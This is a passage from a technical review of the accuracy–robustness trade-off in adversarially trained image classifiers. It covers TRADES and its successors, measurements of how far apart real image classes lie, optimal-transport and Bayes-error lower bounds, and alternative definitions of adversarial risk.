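3. The boundary error is at most the probability that some x′ within the budget gets a different answer from x, whether or not the answer at x was right.
4. When the answers differ, f(x)f(x′) is negative and φ is at least 1. The average of the worst-case φ is therefore at least that probability.

According to the abstract, this bound is the tightest possible "uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". Theorem 3.2 makes this precise for losses that fall to zero as α grows. For every θ between 0 and 1, some distribution, classifier and λ give a gap of θ between robust error and Bayes error, with the two sides of the bound arbitrarily close together. So no smaller function of the same quantities would be a valid bound in every case. The bound may still be very loose for any other distribution,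 such as that of photographs.

The example in the proof has little to do with a trade-off. In the hinge case, it amounts to giving every input an 80% chance of being positive, as above, and choosing a classifier whose score is always slightly below zero. This classifier predicts negative everywhere and is wrong 80% of the time, against 20% for the Bayes classifier. It has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and a small enough λ makes the penalty zero too. The whole 60-point gap is standard error. The Bayes classifier predicts positive everywhere, so it is just as stable, and it has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error.

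Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on real data, using a small network that separates handwritten ones from threes at ε = 0.1. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, a gap they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the actual error.

### The training objective

TRADES minimises a simplified version of the right-hand side. With many classes, the network outputs a list of probabilities p(x), and the objective becomes

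minimise over θ: E[ L(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ].

L is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The weight β is 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities q is from another list p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero only when the two lists of probabilities are identical. If an attack moves a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.23.

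The inner maximisation again uses PGD, but to increase the divergence instead of the loss on the correct label. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps of 0.007 with ε = 0.031, for pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Each attack starts from the image plus random noise with standard deviation 0.001, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient there is also zero and PGD could not move away from it. The optimiser then updates the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the original image plus β times the divergence.

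The adversarial training method from Mądry's group computes its loss only on perturbed images, by comparing the prediction with the label. TRADES keeps the original image in the loss and adds a penalty for any change in the prediction when the image is perturbed, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The penalty can therefore be computed on unlabelled images. It also favours the same prediction throughout the perturbation budget, a requirement that SCORE, a later method, relaxed by redefining the risk.

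The theorem does not quite cover this objective. Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹, relying on λ to compensate, and move λ from inside the loss to outside it. The proof also covers only the two-class case.

### Turning the weight up

A large β makes a stable prediction matter more than a correct one. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. Six of the results follow, with the boundary error computed from the identity:

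| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard error | Boundary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 10.4% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. The last step of the sweep, from 4 to 5, lowers standard accuracy by 1.2 points for a robust accuracy gain of 0.4, which is about as large as the variation between runs. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, raising β across its whole range lowered standard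 accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%.

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, with a width multiplier of 10), the larger network from the 2017 work on adversarial training. With β = 6 it reached 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%. With β = 1 the network reached 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than those for the network from Mądry's group, which had 87.30% standard accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. So the older network had lost more accuracy than its robustness required.

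AutoAttack later lowered the β = 6 network's robust accuracy to 53.08%, according to RobustBench. The network's lead over the 2017 network barely changed, from 9.6 points to 9.0, because the older network also lost 3 points. But the loss function may not explain all of this lead. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that stopping ordinary adversarial training early lowered its robust error by 8 points, enough to match TRADES. The published TRADES results also depended on early stopping, and training to convergence made them significantly worse.

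### Why the identity does not prove a conflict

Zhang and colleagues write that the sweep "verifies our theory on the trade-off". The identity itself allows standard error and boundary error to fall together. If their sum, robust error, were fixed, lowering one would raise the other, but training can change that sum. Both errors can even be zero. If one class is at −1, the other is at +1, and the attacker can move a point by 0.5, the identity holds just as it does on CIFAR-10, and a cut-off at 0 has no standard error and no boundary error.

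The two theorems don't prove a conflict between robustness and accuracy either. Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound on how far robust error can exceed the Bayes error, and it allows the difference to be zero. Proving a conflict would require a lower bound showing that every classifier with few boundary errors has many standard errors. The paper shows this only for its striped example, where every input lies within ε of the other class.

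An appendix does give one lower limit on the share of inputs near the boundary, for classifiers that divide normal or similarly smooth inputs into two equally likely halves. It relies on the same property of half-spaces as the results for Gaussian classes. With standard normal inputs and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, at least about 8% of inputs must lie within 0.1 of the boundary, and a flat boundary through the centre achieves this minimum. This restricts how robust any such classifier can be, but it doesn't create a trade-off, because the limit applies equally to accurate and inaccurate classifiers, and the flat boundary may well be the most accurate too. The limit also depends on inputs filling the space without gaps, whereas real classes may have empty space between them.

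The identity only describes how the errors add up. If a change in training lowers robust error and raises standard error, it must have removed more boundary errors than it added standard errors. The evidence for a conflict on real images comes only from the sweep, which varies one setting of one method. The sweep is relevant to the claim that current methods do not reach both goals, but a different loss could move the whole curve.

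### Criticisms of the penalty

Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found that TRADES was unstable and failed to converge on ImageNet. They attribute this to the move from two classes to a thousand. For a typical ImageNet photograph, the network gives most of the probability to a few classes and almost none to the nearly one thousand others. They argue that these near-zero classes dominate the KL penalty without affecting the predicted label.

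Their explanation is less convincing than the observation. Each term of the divergence is weighted by pᵢ, so a class with a probability of one in a million adds almost nothing unless the attack shrinks that probability by an enormous factor. The tail matters if its small probabilities add up. Suppose the top class has 90% and 999 others share the rest equally, and an attack lowers the top class to 80%. The top class then contributes +0.106 to the divergence and the tail contributes −0.069, so the tail's contribution is comparable in size but not dominant.

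Wu and colleagues replace the penalty with one that pulls the internal features of an attacked image towards those an ordinary network computes for the original. On ImageNet with a ResNet-152 and a budget of 16/255, this raised standard accuracy from 57.6% to 60.4% and accuracy under 1,000 attack steps from 42.1% to 44.2%. The baseline was ordinary adversarial training rather than TRADES, so the result does not test their diagnosis of TRADES. Each attack also aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that can aim for any wrong class.

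Another criticism is that robust training moves the decision boundary further than it needs to. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training widens the margin, the distance from an image to the boundary, more than is warranted along certain adversarial directions. Robustness requires a margin of ε, and a wider margin can take in images from a neighbouring class.

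Their remedy is helper-based adversarial training (HAT). *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as adding one more term to the TRADES objective. The method finds an adversarial perturbation δ, doubles it, and also trains on the resulting image x + 2δ, called the helper example. *HALO* (2025) states that the helper example's label is whatever class an ordinary, non-robust network predicts for x + δ, which is usually the wrong class for x. The TRADES penalty keeps the decision boundary beyond x + δ, and the helper example pulls it back to somewhere before x + 2δ.

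Other successors keep the general scheme of TRADES but change what the robust network is trained to match. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (LBGAT; Cui, 2021) uses the outputs of an ordinary network as a guide. A 2024 entry on RobustBench replaces the KL divergence with a modified, "decoupled" form. The scores below are for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with no extra training data. The HAT row is from *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), and the others are from RobustBench.

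| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| HAT | 86.12% | 51.75% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| Decoupled KL loss | 85.31% | 57.09% |

HAT gains 1.2 points of standard accuracy over TRADES here and loses 1.3 points of robust accuracy, which a smaller β might have achieved too. The case for HAT is stronger when the models being compared both use extra data. With a million synthetic images and a small network, HAT scores 86.86% standard and 57.09% robust accuracy on RobustBench, while an earlier entry with the same architecture and number of synthetic images scores 83.53% and 56.66%. LBGAT is the cleanest comparison in the table, since it has the same architecture as TRADES and the same budget of 0.031. It recovers 3.3 points of standard accuracy and loses 0.2 points of robust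 accuracy, a loss within the noise of a test set this size. Researchers are still looking for such gains, and the stated aim of *Robust Alignment* (2026) is to harmonise standard accuracy and robustness.

### Losses with stronger guarantees

Minimising an upper bound on robust error does not necessarily minimise robust error. In the striped example, as β approaches zero, the TRADES objective leads to the Bayes classifier, whose robust error is 100%. Calibration doesn't help, because it concerns ordinary errors and assumes that the classifier can be any function, whereas training is limited to the functions that one network can represent.

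*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) uses a stricter requirement, the H-consistency bound, where H is the family of functions available to the learner. The bound limits how far a network's robust error can exceed the lowest robust error in H, given how far its surrogate loss exceeds the lowest surrogate loss in H. It includes correction terms that vanish in favourable cases. Convex surrogates, the usual kind, generally don't give a useful bound of this type for robust error.

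Zhong's alternative also adds a stability penalty to an ordinary loss on the original image. The penalty subtracts each other class's score from the correct class's score and measures the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to this list of differences. The guarantee compares the training loss with the lowest value of a different, smaller loss, so even perfect training may leave the bound above zero.

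The thesis appeared online in December 2025, but its experiments seem to date from 2023, since Zhong describes a 2023 study as concurrent work in the chapter. Zhong copied the training set-up of a carefully tuned TRADES baseline from 2020, used no extra data, and averaged the results of three runs. Robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. CIFAR-100 has images like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photos of house numbers.

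| Dataset and network | TRADES, standard / robust | Zhong's loss, standard / robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.33% / 55.19% | 84.50% / 55.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.21% / 56.70% | 85.59% / 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.34% / 57.05% | 86.16% / 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.56% / 29.93% | 63.10% / 31.05% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34-20 | 93.03% / 57.84% | 93.98% / 58.13% |

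The new loss gives higher standard and robust accuracy in every row. For the smallest network, the gain in standard accuracy is within the variation between runs, but most of the other gains are well outside it. The gains are small compared with the improvement TRADES itself got from better tuning. The tuned WideResNet-28-10 has fewer layers than the network in the original paper and uses the same kind of loss, yet its robust accuracy is 2.1 points higher and its standard accuracy only 0.6 points lower.

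## Are real image classes far enough apart for both to be possible?

The distributions that force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness have classes that touch or overlap. If photographs of cats never come close to photographs of dogs, those distributions are a poor model of these photographs, and one classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four standard image datasets and concluded that the trade-off is not inherent.

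### The nearest images of different classes

A classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust only if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the largest change an attacker can make. If a cat image and a dog image are no more than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either one into it. The classifier gives that halfway image a single label, so the attack succeeds on at least one of the two originals. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart.

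For every training image, they searched the whole training set for the closest image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance and an exact search. They then did the same for every test image, again searching the training set. The smallest distances they found were:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Closest pair, both training images | Closest pair, test and training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
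| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In all four datasets, images from different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. The closest two images from different classes in CIFAR-10 are 3.4 times as far apart as robustness at 8/255 requires, though in SVHN the ratio is only 1.5. The perturbation budget used for Restricted ImageNet is about a third of the usual 4/255, but its classes are easily far enough apart for 4/255 too.

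The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, because one picture appears twice, labelled as a one and as a five, and another is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more training images are very noisy. With the duplicates included, the minimum distance between classes is zero in both datasets. Removing them seems fair, because any classifier must get at least one copy of a picture with two labels wrong, even without an attacker.

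### From separated classes to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues prove that r-separation is enough for a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy. The proof builds one from distances. For each class i, let dist(x, i) be the distance from x to the nearest point that class i could ever produce, including points outside any sample. The score for class i is

f_i(x) = dist(x, i) / r,

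and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

1. Moving from x to x′ changes the distance to any class by at most ‖x′ − x‖, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most ‖x′ − x‖/r, which makes f locally Lipschitz with constant 1/r.
2. If x belongs to class y, its score for y is 0. All other classes are at least 2r away, so their scores are at least 2, and the classifier labels x correctly.
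3. An attacker who moves x by less than r changes every score by less than 1. The score for y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label does not change.

The theorem gives the radius as r, but two scores can tie at a distance of exactly r, so strictly speaking the guarantee covers only perturbations smaller than r.

Suppose the input is a single number, the negative class fills the interval from 0 to 0.3, and the positive class fills the interval from 0.7 to 1. The gap is 0.4, so r is 0.2. A negative example at 0.3 has scores of 0 for negative and 2 for positive. If an attacker pushes it to 0.49, the scores become 0.95 and 1.05, and the answer is still negative because that class has the lower score. With two classes, we can use a single score instead, which is the distance to the negative class minus the distance to the positive class, divided by 2r. This score is −1 at 0.3,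 rises in a straight line to +1 at 0.7, and changes sign at 0.5. If the attacker could move inputs by 0.25, examples from both classes could reach 0.5, and no classifier would be robust on all of them.

The smoothness of the scores matters only relative to the gap between them. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that dividing all of a network's scores by a large enough constant makes any network 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does. Dividing the scores doesn't change the network's labels or make it more robust. The proof above establishes robustness because the scores change by less than 1 while the gap between them is 2.

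Béthune and colleagues also prove that a 1-Lipschitz neural network with no standard errors exists whenever the classes are separated. But separation removes the trade-off only up to a certain perturbation budget. They show that the classifier with the largest average margin, counting errors as negative margins, can be barely more accurate than guessing even when the classes do not overlap.

### What the separation argument answers

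Yang and colleagues use their result to challenge the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, in which a robust classifier has to give up thousands of weak features. They object that the construction's classes are not separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features have normal distributions, which are unbounded. They add that the construction's bound holds only if the perturbation budget ε is at least 2η, twice the mean of a weak feature, whereas the usual budgets are far smaller than the separation between classes in real data.

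The description of the construction is correct, but the measurements do not show that photographs differ from it. A large sample from that construction would pass the nearest-neighbour test by a wider margin than CIFAR-10 does, even though its classes overlap. The comparison of budgets is also flawed, because η is the average signal in one weak feature, while separation is a distance between whole inputs. We therefore cannot infer from a large separation whether ε exceeds 2η.

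An appendix to the paper offers more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues trained networks of standard design that had access to the test images during training, and then tested them on those images:

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training on the test images is an unfair advantage, and they present the networks only as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist. An ordinary network can evidently represent a function that is both accurate and robust on all these images. That was already likely, since adversarial training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and here the test images were also used for training. When Yang and colleagues trained without the test images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10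 was around 50% at best, which they attribute to current training methods.

### Why a finite sample passes so easily

The theorem concerns every image a class could produce, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues concede this and say their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

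If none of 10,000 test images lies within 2ε of a differently labelled training image, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of new images do. This bound covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, so it doesn't show that the classes themselves are more than 2ε apart. A new photograph of a cat could be very close to some possible photograph of a dog without being close to any dog in the training set. With 3,072 numbers per image, the space of possible images is large enough to allow this.

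The ℓ∞ norm makes the test even easier to pass, because a CIFAR-10 pair fails only if all 3,072 numbers agree to within 16 levels out of 255, which almost never happens with two unrelated photographs. In this norm, changing one colour value of one pixel in a cat picture by 55 levels puts it further from the original than the closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are from each other, even though the two cat pictures don't differ in any way that matters for recognising cats.

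Yang and colleagues ran a check that shows how much of the separation has to do with the classes. They kept the images, assigned labels at random, and measured the smallest distances again:

| Dataset | Twice the budget | Closest training pair, random labels | Closest test–training pair, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
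| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When images are labelled at random, the minimum distance between MNIST images with different labels falls from 0.737 to 0.231. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* presents results like this as evidence that different classes are further apart than images of the same class, which is reasonable for MNIST. With random labels, SVHN's training images and Restricted ImageNet are no longer far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In Restricted ImageNet, this happens because some pictures appear more than once and the copies get different labels.

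MNIST and CIFAR-10 still pass the separation test when their labels are random. On CIFAR-10, randomising the labels reduces the average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour only from 0.479 to 0.476. If we treat the sample as the whole distribution, as the argument for real labels does, the theorem also implies that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for randomly labelled CIFAR-10. But no classifier could label new images from that task better than chance, so passing the test can't be good evidence about new images.

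Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. They cite the separation measurements with approval, but add that the trade-off has to be judged together with generalisation (how well a network does on images it has not seen).

### A robust classifier can exist and still be unlearnable

Even if the true classes are separated, a learner may not be able to find the robust classifier from a finite number of examples. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family.

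Each input has d − 1 strong features, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one weak feature. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to every combination of strong features. The weak feature equals the label times a tiny number δ. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Applying φ to the signs of the strong features gives the right label every time, and a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change those signs. So a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.
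2. The sign of the weak feature also gives the right label every time. A learner can use it without knowing φ, so perfect standard accuracy takes no effort.
3. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the weak feature to zero. The classifier then has to know φ.
4. Since φ is arbitrary, its value on the combinations in the training set reveals nothing about the others, and on those the learner can only guess.

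With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 strong features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. Two inputs with different labels differ in at least one strong feature, so they are at least 2 apart. The problem is therefore r-separated with r = 1, and the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies. It guarantees that the classifier in step 1 exists, but no learner can find that classifier from this much data.

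Prach and Lampert also prove a result in the other direction. If each of the d input numbers lies between 0 and 1, and some classifier has perfect robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of δ, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough for a simple nearest-neighbour rule to average 99% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2. If CIFAR-10's classes were 0.212 apart everywhere, δ would be about 0.106 and the formula would give 37 × 10^3072 images. A better method might need vastly fewer, but separation alone doesn't guarantee that.

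The construction is artificial, since real labels are not arbitrary functions of the visible features. Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the same structure in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into principal components, which are directions in the input space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. They then kept only the 16 strongest components and those after the 512th. On this version, ordinary training reached 86% standard accuracy, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint directions that predict the label well and strong ones that generalise badly. But the experiment left out the components in between, so it exaggerates the problem for complete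 images.

Prach and Lampert accept that a robust and accurate classifier exists for images, because human vision seems to be one. Human vision is better evidence of this than distances between samples, since people recognise photographs they have never seen. If people label almost every photograph correctly, and still do so after any allowed change, then photographs of different classes can rarely be within 2ε of each other.

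### Lower bounds from matching images

Separation is an all-or-nothing property, and a single close pair destroys it. A more informative calculation asks how many errors the close pairs force. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked this out for two equally common classes:

1. Take the same number of images, k, from each class.
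2. Link two images of different classes if they are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can then make them identical, so every classifier fails on at least one of them.
3. Pair up as many linked images as possible, using each image only once. If there are M pairs, every classifier makes at least M errors on the 2k images, so its robust error is at least M/2k.

With 2,000 images per class and 200 pairs, for example, the robust error would be at least 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this minimum. For general distributions, they express the same idea as an optimal transport problem, in which one class's probability is moved onto the other's with as little as possible moving farther than 2ε. If C is the smallest fraction that must move farther than 2ε, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2.

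They applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. With an ℓ∞ attacker, the bound stayed at zero until a budget of about 0.2, over six times the usual 8/255. With an ℓ2 attacker, an adversarially trained network's error exceeded the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Beyond a budget of 1.5, training no longer converged.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) independently reached a similar result. For another pair of CIFAR-10 classes, its bound was still zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255. Yang and colleagues cite both papers as further evidence against an inevitable trade-off, but these bounds are not separate evidence about the distribution. They are computed by pairing images of different classes that lie within 2ε of each other, so if there are no such pairs, the bound has to be zero.

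Across the three sets of measurements, the apparent gap shrinks as the sample grows. Bhagoji and colleagues compared 4 million pairs of images and found none closer than about 0.4. Pydi and Jog compared tens of millions and found none within 0.31. The minimum for the full CIFAR-10 training set, which has over a billion pairs with different labels, is 0.212. The choice of classes accounts for some of the difference, but adding images can lower the minimum and never raise it, and nobody knows what value it would approach.

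Pydi and Jog warn that the bound for the true distribution may not be zero at large budgets. To see what overlap would do, they replaced each image with a normal distribution centred on it, with standard deviation σ. They kept the original matching and calculated the lowest robust error for each matched pair exactly. If the centres are a distance D apart and the budget is ε, this error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (D/2 − ε)/σ. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and the largest σ they tried, the bound rose from 0 to 25%.

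That σ was half the average distance between images of the two classes. The 25% implies that σ was roughly 9 for every number in the image, on a scale where black to white spans 1. Noise that large would hide the picture completely, and the same formula gives an error of about 16% even without an attacker. The 25% is therefore not an estimate for photographs, but it does show how strongly the answer depends on assumptions about the space between the images.

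### Does Bayes error cap robust accuracy on CIFAR-10?

A much more pessimistic estimate came from Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They put the highest possible certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 67.49%, for an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255. They derive this limit from the data distribution, so it should apply to the true robust accuracy of any classifier, whether or not anyone can certify it. The calculation has four steps:

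1. Estimate the distribution of each class by placing a smooth bump on every image and adding the bumps up (kernel density estimation).
2. Spread this distribution out by replacing every point with a uniform distribution over all its allowed perturbations. This can only increase the overlap between classes, so the Bayes error stays the same or rises.
3. Find where the most probable label changes in the spread-out distribution. Count all the probability near enough to such a boundary for a further perturbation to cross it as lost.
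4. For the rest, add the probability that the most probable label is wrong.

The second step is sound if the estimated distribution is right. Random perturbations cause no more errors than worst-case ones, so the Bayes error after spreading is a lower limit on robust error.

The third step perturbs the data twice. The spread-out points have already moved by up to ε, and the formula then lets them move by ε again. In the earlier example on a line, with both classes uniform and equally common and a budget of 0.19, a cut-off at 0.5 makes no standard or robust errors, but Zhang and Sun's formula gives a minimum robust error of 12.7%. A cap computed this way can therefore be well below the robust accuracy a classifier can achieve.

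The first step is uncertain too. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the width of the bumps largely decides how much the classes overlap. This is the main reason the published limits disagree:

| Estimate for CIFAR-10 | What surrounds each image | Budget | Lowest possible robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhagoji and colleagues (two classes) | Nothing | ℓ∞, up to about 0.2 | 0% |
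| Pydi and Jog (two classes) | Nothing | ℓ∞, 40/255 | 0% |
| Pydi and Jog (two classes) | Very strong normal noise | ℓ2, 3 | 25% |
| Zhang and Sun (ten classes) | A smooth bump fitted to the data | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 32.5% |

In reply to the finding that real datasets are well separated, Zhang and Sun argue that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some images have no certain label. They cite CIFAR-10H, for which many people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on over a third of them. This is a good objection to treating the classes as strictly separated, but uncertain labels account for little of the cap. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error, before any spreading, at between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing images), so most of the 32.5% comes from the later steps.

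*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the approach to a weaker goal, in which a classifier only has to be right with high probability over the allowed perturbations. The resulting limit on error is more lenient because it equals the Bayes-error limit for full robustness at a much smaller perturbation budget.

A published result already exceeds the 67.49% cap. Zhang and Sun wrote that existing methods had raised certified accuracy from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. But Salman, Li and colleagues had reported 68.2% at the same budget, with 86.2% standard accuracy, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Their classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, a technique called randomised smoothing, and each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Zhang and Sun's figures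 evidently leave out such probabilistic certificates, although their limit covers every classifier. The 0.7-point excess is not decisive on its own, because a different set of 10,000 test images could shift the result by about half a point.

Attack-based results exceed the cap by more. The best networks on RobustBench have a robust accuracy of about 74% at 8/255, and their robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 2/255 must be at least as high. These figures are upper estimates, but the cap could hold only if the attacks at 8/255 had missed weaknesses in at least one in sixteen test images.

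## Does the answer depend on how adversarial risk is defined?

Nearly all the limits and trade-offs described so far use a definition of adversarial risk that compares a classifier's answer on a perturbed input with the original input's label. This is reasonable as long as the perturbation doesn't change the true class. In the striped example, however, the attacker moves points into a stripe where the correct label is different, so this definition counts the correct label as an error. Several researchers argue that at least part of the trade-off comes from defining errors this way.

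### What to compare the answer with

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions of adversarial risk by what they compare the classifier's output with. Let f be the classifier, c(x) the true label of x, and x′ any input within ε of x.

- Corrupted-instance risk is Pr[ f(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ ]. This is the usual robust error.
- Prediction-change risk is Pr[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ ]. It ignores the truth, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has a risk of zero.
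- Error-region risk is Pr[ f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ ]. Here the attacker has to reach an input that the classifier really gets wrong.

If no allowed perturbation changes the true label, corrupted-instance and error-region risk are equal. If the classifier also labels every original input correctly, all three risks are equal. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still uses the same three definitions.

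Outside those conditions the numbers can differ a lot. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, the true rule is "positive if these five bits are all 1", and the learned rule requires fifty bits to be 1. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker must flip 25 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 6 on average to reach an input where the two rules disagree. Measured by prediction change, the learned rule looks at least four times as robust as it is.

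Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and error-region risk "exact in the ball". They prefer the exact version because even the true labelling function can fail under the constant one. Their example is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%. Conversely, a classifier can have no corrupted-instance risk but a positive error-region risk if the true label changes close to some data points and the classifier's answer doesn't.

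Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, leave the decision to a reference labeller g, which for photographs would be a person. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if

f(x) = g(x) = g(x′) and f(x′) ≠ g(x′).

A perturbation counts as adversarial if the classifier agreed with the labeller on the original input and the perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the labeller's. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have such a perturbation within the budget. Mistakes on the original inputs count only towards the standard error, so training can minimise R_std + λR_adv, where λ sets the weight on robustness.

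### The two constructions, scored again

The two best-known examples of a trade-off look very different under these definitions. The table covers Zhang and colleagues' stripes, each as wide as the budget, and Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which has one strong feature, x₁, and ten thousand weak ones. For x₁, only the sign is used. The true labels in the last two columns come from the Bayes classifier, while the corrupted-instance column still uses the sampled labels.

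| Rule | Standard error | Corrupted-instance | Prediction-change | Error-region | Reference labeller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes: Bayes classifier | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stripes: always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Weak features: Bayes classifier | 0.05% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak features: sign of x₁ | 5% | 5% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Weak features: sign of the average | 0.13% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

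Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in the last two columns, because the Bayes classifier has the lowest standard error and no adversarial risk in both distributions. Error-region risk also reverses the usual ranking, because the two rules that look robust under the usual definition keep the same prediction when the true label changes.

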